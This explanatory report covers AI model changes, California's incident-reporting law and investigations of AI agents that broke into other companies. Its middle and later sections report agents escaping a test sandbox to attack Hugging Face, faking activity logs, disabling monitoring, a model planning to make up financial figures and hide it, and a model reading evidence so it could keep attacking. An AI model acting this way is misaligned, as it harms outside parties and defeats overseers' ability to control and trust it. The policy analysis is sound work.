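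| Filters | Block, weaken or redirect some requests | Fable 5's restriction on AI development | No |
| Routing | Chooses the server or model that answers | Sonnet 4's misdirected requests, August 2025 | No |
| Serving software | Runs the model and picks each word | The bug that dropped the likeliest word, August 2025 | No |

The spring 2026 changes did not affect the API, so a company that had built its own programming tool on it would not have been affected. The 2025 faults did affect API customers, and a request could still have gone to the wrong server even if it specified a particular version of Sonnet 4.

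Filters can make a large difference even when the weights are identical. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered, with some safeguards removed, only to vetted partners. On 89 programming tasks, each tried five times, Anthropic reported scores of 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Fable 5's filters interrupted 20.9% of the attempts and passed the remaining work on them to Opus 4.8. A deployer who knew only that the weights were the same would have expected the same scores.

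The hidden restriction went further, because one of the methods Anthropic listed was a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of weights or adds new ones. So a promise to keep a snapshot's weights fixed would mean little unless it also ruled out these changes while the model is running.

### How outsiders can detect a change

The obvious method is to ask the same questions before and after a suspected change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked each version whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

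Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, objected that the study had measured a change in habits rather than a loss of ability. The first version of the paper used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost its ability. A later version added an equal number of non-primes, which produced the figures above. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on such a test, so the June result looks like little more than a fixed habit. The March version did better when told to reason step by step, but the June version barely benefited. It may have stopped following that instruction without losing any mathematical ability.

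For a deployer, though, a change in how a model usually responds can be just as damaging. The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would fail.

Later research looks at individual answers as well as averages. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) studies "negative flips", questions that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. If an update corrects 80 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 30, the average score rises by five percentage points, but a business that depends on those 30 answers is worse off. The researchers trained a small add-on that reduced negative flips by up to 40% in the move from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Developers can therefore reduce this damage,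 but they need to measure it first.

Outsiders can also look for changes without marking answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), collected several answers to each prompt and tested statistically whether they came from the same model as a reference set. They found that 11 of 31 services selling access to Meta's Llama models gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Claude's weights to produce a reference set, but a customer could save a large sample of Claude's answers and compare new ones with it. This would reveal a change without showing whether it was for the worse.

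Small faults are very hard to catch this way. If p₁ is the share of correct answers before a change and p₂ the share after it, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

questions on each occasion. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally answered 90% of a set of questions correctly, but only 60% when a request went to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, average accuracy would fall by just 0.24 percentage points, and the tester would need about 250,000 questions each time. With 16% misdirected, about 740 would be enough. An outsider could have caught the fault at its worst but would probably have missed it for the first three weeks.

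Testers would also have to send the questions in many separate conversations, because follow-up messages tended to reach the same server. A tester who ran the check every day would get a false alarm about once every twenty days, so they should test again after one bad result before making an accusation.

Comparing different sellers of the same model could work better. At the worst point, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service went to the wrong servers, but the figure never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and was below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester who sent the same questions to all three at the end of August might have found that Anthropic's service gave worse answers. That would have pointed to a fault in how Anthropic was running the model rather than in the model itself.

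None of these methods would have worked well against Fable 5's hidden restriction. A general test would rarely include the kind of request it covered, and a specialist who got a weak answer would have had little to compare it with. The public knew about the restriction because somebody read Anthropic's disclosure of it on page 13.

### What a useful notice would contain

The three episodes suggest that a notice of a behaviour change should cover:

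- the models and services affected, and the layer at which the change happened
- when it started and, for a fault, when it ended
- the share of requests and the share of users affected
- the expected effect on answers, including any tasks on which the model did worse in tests
- the reason for the change
- how users can keep the old behaviour, if they can, and where to report problems.

Deployers would need notice of planned changes early enough to test them, perhaps two weeks ahead. If a change was accidental, the company could publish a short warning within a day or two of confirming the problem and explain the cause later. Urgent security changes could take effect at once, with a notice on the same day.

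In August 2025, such a rule would have helped only at the end, because Anthropic did not know about the faults when they began. A duty to announce every routine server adjustment would have sent users a great many notices they could not use. The rule would, however, have required Anthropic to report on its status page the share of users affected as well as the share of requests. A firm that had used Sonnet 4 to write software that month would then have had more reason to recheck the work.

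Advance notice would have helped Claude Code users more. Before 4 March, Anthropic could have told them that medium effort would be faster but slightly less capable, and asked them to pick a setting. It did explain the change, but it chose for everyone who ignored the message. A notice on 26 March would have described the intended deletion of old reasoning but not the bug, which nobody had found yet. Even so, users whose sessions became repetitive after a break could have suspected that change, and Anthropic might have found the cause sooner.

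The word limits are a similar case. Anthropic introduced them on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so users who saw worse code could not easily tell which change had caused it. Anthropic's tests had found no problem by then, so in an honest notice it would have predicted no loss of quality. Publishing the new instruction would still have let programmers try the model with and without it.

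Anthropic announced Fable 5's restriction in general terms on the day of release, which was more than it did for some of the other changes, but the people affected could not tell when it applied to them. They needed a message each time it did. Such a message can name the broad category of the restriction without revealing how the filter works, as Anthropic's messages have done since the reversal. People who want to get round the filter also learn when they have triggered it, which was Anthropic's original worry, but the company already accepted that risk for cybersecurity and biology, where the possible harm is at least as serious.

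A public record of these notices would also preserve what the company had said. Anthropic's revised system card notes that an earlier version described the restriction differently, but it leaves out the original paragraph. Readers can now find that paragraph quoted by Willison and in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Developers report on their largest models to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, but a deployer whose product has started to fail needs the information too.

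## California's reporting law and the Hugging Face break-in

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that train the most powerful AI models to report certain accidents to the state. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test at OpenAI. A state official later told lawmakers that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold.

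### Who must report, and what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any for later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from their internal use of their own models. All frontier developers must report incidents, whatever their revenue.

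Deployers have no such duty, but they can still submit a report through the state's online portal, which is open to the public as well as to developers. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, explains this in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
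- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

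A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or deployer cannot get one through a records request. The state may share them with lawmakers, other agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual summary that leaves out names. The reporting rules do not require anyone to tell the victim.

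The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the bill digest published by the law firm Sidley. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate leading AI developers. His first, SB 1047, would have required them to have annual outside audits and a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

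The new bill also gained an audit requirement in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual outside checks on whether developers were following their own safety rules. The committee delayed the start until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer required audits, and the committee listed this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, though Anthropic supported the bill.

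| | Earlier drafts, 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Access to weights | Reportable whether or not it causes harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
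| Casualties that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The changes in the table narrowed the law or weakened its penalties, except for the lower casualty threshold, which widened the law.

In February 2026 Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). They returned sooner, but in a weaker form. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite the CBS headline, neither law requires companies to use an auditor, according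 to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The narrower definitions of an incident mattered much more in the July break-in than the removal of the 2025 audit clause. Restoring that clause would have made no difference, because the first audit would still have been more than three years away.

### Did the break-in count?

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

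Nobody reported that the agents had taken a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt, so the rule on weights did not apply. Even if the agents had copied the weights of OpenAI's most advanced model, the rule would have applied only if someone had died or been injured as a result. Under the July 2025 draft, the copying alone would have been reportable.

The rule on catastrophic harm did not apply either, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The agents' behaviour was still close to what lawmakers had in mind, since the agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company's computers without anyone telling them to.

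OpenAI had also lost control of the agents in any ordinary sense, though SB 53 does not define "loss of control." Again, no one died or was injured. Under the earlier draft, Hugging Face's losses might have been enough if the cost of responding to an intrusion counted as financial damage.

That leaves deception, the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if it causes no harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for deception in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of them uncertain. They noted that the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That finding makes it much easier to argue that the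 incident involved deception.

The exception for tests probably would not have excused OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. Arnold and Llerena read the exception the same way. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exception.

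The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm, and that an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. But the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and these models had just carried one out against a real company. SB 53 does not specify how large the increase must be or what to compare it with.

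Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control. His conclusion about deception was defensible, but he gave it more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings about the logs.

Even a duty to report might not have achieved much in this case. If OpenAI discovered its role on about 21 July, it would have had until early August to send the state a short, confidential description of an incident already in the news. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the report could have left unanswered, including how OpenAI found the breach, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how soon it told the people affected.

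A reporting deadline would have mattered more in other cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

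### Proposals to widen the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a requirement that AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, found OpenAI's talk of supporting the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He said policymakers were still getting used to the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release.

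OpenAI's request was fairly narrow. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposed wording, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but the quoted passage does not itself require developers to report what they find.

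OpenAI's wording also covers only harm to outsiders. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. This behaviour is closer to what SB 53 means by deception than the Hugging Face attack is, because it did not happen in a test. It still might not be reportable under the current law if it did not show enough catastrophic risk, or under OpenAI's wording if no outsider's data was at stake.

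On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November and is not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations include wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and compulsory testing by licensed auditors. Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work quickly with them to pass "full incident reporting". The 2025 definitions apply until lawmakers change them.

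New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline but keep California's definitions.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Usual deadline | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | The four kinds of critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
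| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| California, November proposal | Needs legislation | 48 hours | A wider range of incidents |

If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument that it didn't need to report. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the break-ins disclosed so far has clearly met the shared definition. A shorter deadline gets news to officials sooner only when an incident meets that definition.

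No federal law clearly requires such reports either. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, under rules with their own definition of a serious incident.

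### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September OpenAI introduced its own system for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers or users did not intend. It published six reports of such behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The system covers unauthorised actions, attempts to avoid oversight and unapproved cooperation between models, from development to public use. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

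In one of the six cases, a model could not find a source for its answer, so it put a file of research data on the internet and planned to cite that file. In another, a model left itself instructions to make up missing financial figures and hide this from the user. Neither case would come close to being reportable under SB 53, but the second would interest any firm that uses the model for its accounts.

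Any OpenAI employee can report a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*. Complicated cases, especially those involving other organisations, may take longer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the uploaded research file to October 2025, so the public heard about it eleven months later.

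For people who depend on the model, this system is more useful than SB 53 in two ways. It covers much more, and its reports are public. But OpenAI decides what to disclose and can change the rules. OpenAI has said it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Without such criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company publishes few reports because its models behave well or because it isn't disclosing problems.

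### The state's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, using older, general laws rather than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. A case under federal computer crime law would have been awkward, because prosecutors must prove that the attacker intended to break in, and here the attacker was an AI agent.

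According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 attacks on other companies, but judging by the count, the state's definitions seem to leave out a lot. Bonta's office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

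The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, that would be $200,000 per defendant, but the total could be far higher if it counted every person who saw a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

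OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would never put in a voluntary report. But a lawsuit starts only after something has gone wrong, and other developers may wait years to learn from it. So some researchers want developers to report incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not.

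### Should developers report near misses?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious near misses and for developers to share what they learn. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only after mass harm, the government will learn little from them that it would not find out anyway. They add that SB 53's rule on deception is backwards, because a developer may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the incident was deceptive or showed greater risk, and the report was supposed to help establish that.

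California passed SB 53 largely to collect such evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating information about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. The law served that purpose badly in July, when officials got their evidence from two companies' public statements and, later, from investigators whom OpenAI had chosen to let in.

The Office of Emergency Services has defended a narrower trigger for reporting. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to find, and sorting them would take time that staff could spend on an emergency.

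How serious this problem would be depends on the wording. If six developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the state would receive about nine reports a week, which a small team could read. A duty to report every unauthorised action could produce far more. A developer that ran ten million agent tasks a month, with such an action in one of every 10,000, would have to file 1,000 reports a month, most of them probably about minor mistakes.

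The visa applications filed by an Anthropic model are a borderline case. According to Hoefer, a model that Anthropic was testing could not open a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. An urgent report for each application would have been excessive, but officials would want to know that a test had reached a real government service, and that it happened again three months later.

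The other worry is that wider reporting would discourage candour. A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully, or to describe a failure so vaguely that it doesn't seem to qualify. The lawsuit could strengthen that incentive for other developers, because the state has used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. OpenAI gave the state its count of more than 80 incidents, and Bonta used the figure when he announced the case, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring.

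GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. The state could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence but remain free to prove the same facts from other records, so a company would lose little by being candid. Protection that covered the incident itself could let a reckless developer escape liability by reporting it.

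Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Developers could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency, and could put less urgent incidents in periodic reports. The state could let developers combine these incidents and leave out identifying details. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting a problem by not looking for it.

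The best trigger for an urgent notice would be a fact that a developer can establish quickly, such as a model getting into somebody else's system without permission. That would cover Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the three companies that Gemini hacked, and nobody would have to decide whether the model had been deceptive. Lawmakers could add the theft of weights and the disabling of a developer's monitoring, which can be dangerous before anyone outside is affected. The visa applications and most of the cases in OpenAI's voluntary reports could go into a quarterly summary. Developers would still argue about borderline cases, but far fewer than under a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

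### Everyday harms

Even with a broader rule on near misses, these laws would not cover most of the harm that ordinary users might suffer. Suppose someone dies after taking the wrong dose of a medicine on a model's advice. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, the model has not deceived its developer, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The developer has not lost control in the sense lawmakers probably intended, because the model was answering a question as it normally does. For the same reasons, the laws would probably not cover the deaths of Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan, whose parents blame ChatGPT's advice about drugs and medicine, even if everything the parents allege is true.

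Widespread harm may not count either, because SB 53 counts casualties from "a single incident". If OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 had led more than 50 users to seriously injure themselves, the injuries would have happened in separate conversations. The July 2025 draft also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to add such cases together. But neither version lists flattery as a kind of dangerous behaviour.

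The law also doesn't require anyone to report a hiring tool that repeatedly rejects good candidates, an update that makes a model worse at writing code, or an outage that stops a clinic's chat service, unless the failure leads to a catastrophe of the kind the law specifies. These are the failures a deployer is most likely to encounter.

The laws also miss harm from less powerful models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the 10²⁶ threshold but does not require it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, calls for independent reporting that covers open models and the agents people build with them. It cites University of Toronto research showing that models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. In such a case there may be no large developer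 monitoring the model, so a victim or researcher would have to make the first report.

Other laws cover some everyday harms. In September 2026 California passed Adam's Law, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to children to assess the risks before releasing a new one and to have a plan for users in crisis, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. The law excludes several kinds of chatbot, including those used for customer service. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to children, dangerous medical advice and other alleged effects of ChatGPT.

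Public counts of AI incidents depend largely on which incidents become public. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. The difference suggests that the two projects are counting different things. Neither count can show how often a particular model gives dangerous advice.

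California's November recommendations would not change this. CalMatters reports that they cover only catastrophic risk, not automated discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. The recommendations argue that testing for other harms will be easier once the state has qualified auditors to test for catastrophic risks. That may be true, but developers would still have no duty to tell anyone when they discovered that a faulty update had been giving patients the wrong dose.

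## The outside investigation at OpenAI: how much access an auditor needs

In late July 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research. OpenAI paid them no fee. It set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. They could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from what they published.

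### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt were originally due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The seven questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement ruled out everything else, including whether the agents had behaved like this at other times, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

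OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while working. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the main model in the incident, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and rely on what OpenAI selected.

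To find out what was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of these messages concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and then offered a fuller set of transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
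|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | About 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their logs, the fact most relevant to California's rule about deception. They would probably have missed it if OpenAI had limited them to the original two days. Their freedom to describe the gaps in their evidence seems to have helped them get more data. They had offered to continue with the smaller set as long as they could explain its limits, and OpenAI provided more after reading a draft that explained them.

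Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

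OpenAI gave the outside investigators about $400,000 of free computing and eventually let them use it ten times as fast. Another developer's open-weight model, running on OpenAI's machines, could have rechecked a sample without sending OpenAI's secrets to a rival.

### Was it a good precedent?

The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions at a busy time. In a footnote, they also admitted worrying that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This worry affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

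Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation that lasted six days and relied heavily on unreliable AI agents was not a complete study. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators had listed the same weaknesses themselves.

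The redactions probably did less damage than the list of excluded topics, because the investigators had at least seen the missing material. Their private draft quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased others. They also published a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, though readers have to trust them on this.

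Nobody can give a similar assurance about questions the investigators were not allowed to pursue. A hospital or bank that uses OpenAI's models would want to know whether this kind of behaviour was common and whether the repairs would work, but the agreement excluded both questions. OpenAI later counted more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that the possibility of a wider pattern was worth investigating.

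METR had already asked for more. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, it published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead each investigation or review it in depth. They would run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally they could also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expected this to take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was a narrower inquiry of this kind.

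In October METR said that outsiders evaluating unreleased models would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones.

By then, Anthropic had agreed to broader terms for an investigation of four break-ins by its own models. METR got an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. Before the investigation began, Anthropic found the fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, in a batch that its own search had missed.

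### What each level of access reveals

People often divide an auditor's access to a model into black-box access, which covers only its inputs and outputs, and white-box access, which also covers its internal workings. An investigation of a company needs more than access to its models.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to questions the auditor chooses | How often the model makes a particular error or treats groups differently |
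| Word probabilities | The probability the model gave to each word | Uncertainty, or changes too small to show in the text |
| Internal activations | The numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works | Signs that a written explanation does not match what produced the answer |
| Training data | The material and rewards the developer used | Where a behaviour came from |
| Documents | Risk assessments, test results and incident records | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims |
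| Staff | The people who built, tested and ran the model | What the documents leave out |

An auditor can have some kinds of access without others. The investigators at OpenAI had access to documents, staff and chains of thought, but they could not even ask the main model a question.

The investigators at OpenAI could not re-run the main model, so they had to rely on its written reasoning. Anthropic's experience shows why that matters. On 30 July it described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it took a harsher view, after its staff had re-run one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the transcript with the evidence edited. The model mostly carried on attacking even when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.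 Its activations gave weak additional evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also said that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

Training data can matter just as much. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only use its API. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective.

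Documents let an auditor check an argument without repeating all the work behind it. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

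Staff can tell an auditor where to look. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots."

### Measuring what access is worth

More access should help an auditor, but companies resist giving it, so knowing how much each kind adds would be useful. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied three resources: how far into the model a probe had access, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, which they called compute.

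The researchers first gave the probe only the model's output, then the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, then the model's internal layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, then drew lines connecting combinations that did equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource with more of another.

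| Task for the probe | Models it audited | Queries | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Spot a developer passing off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Spot a lie in a chatbot's reply | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

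In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap

Δ = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

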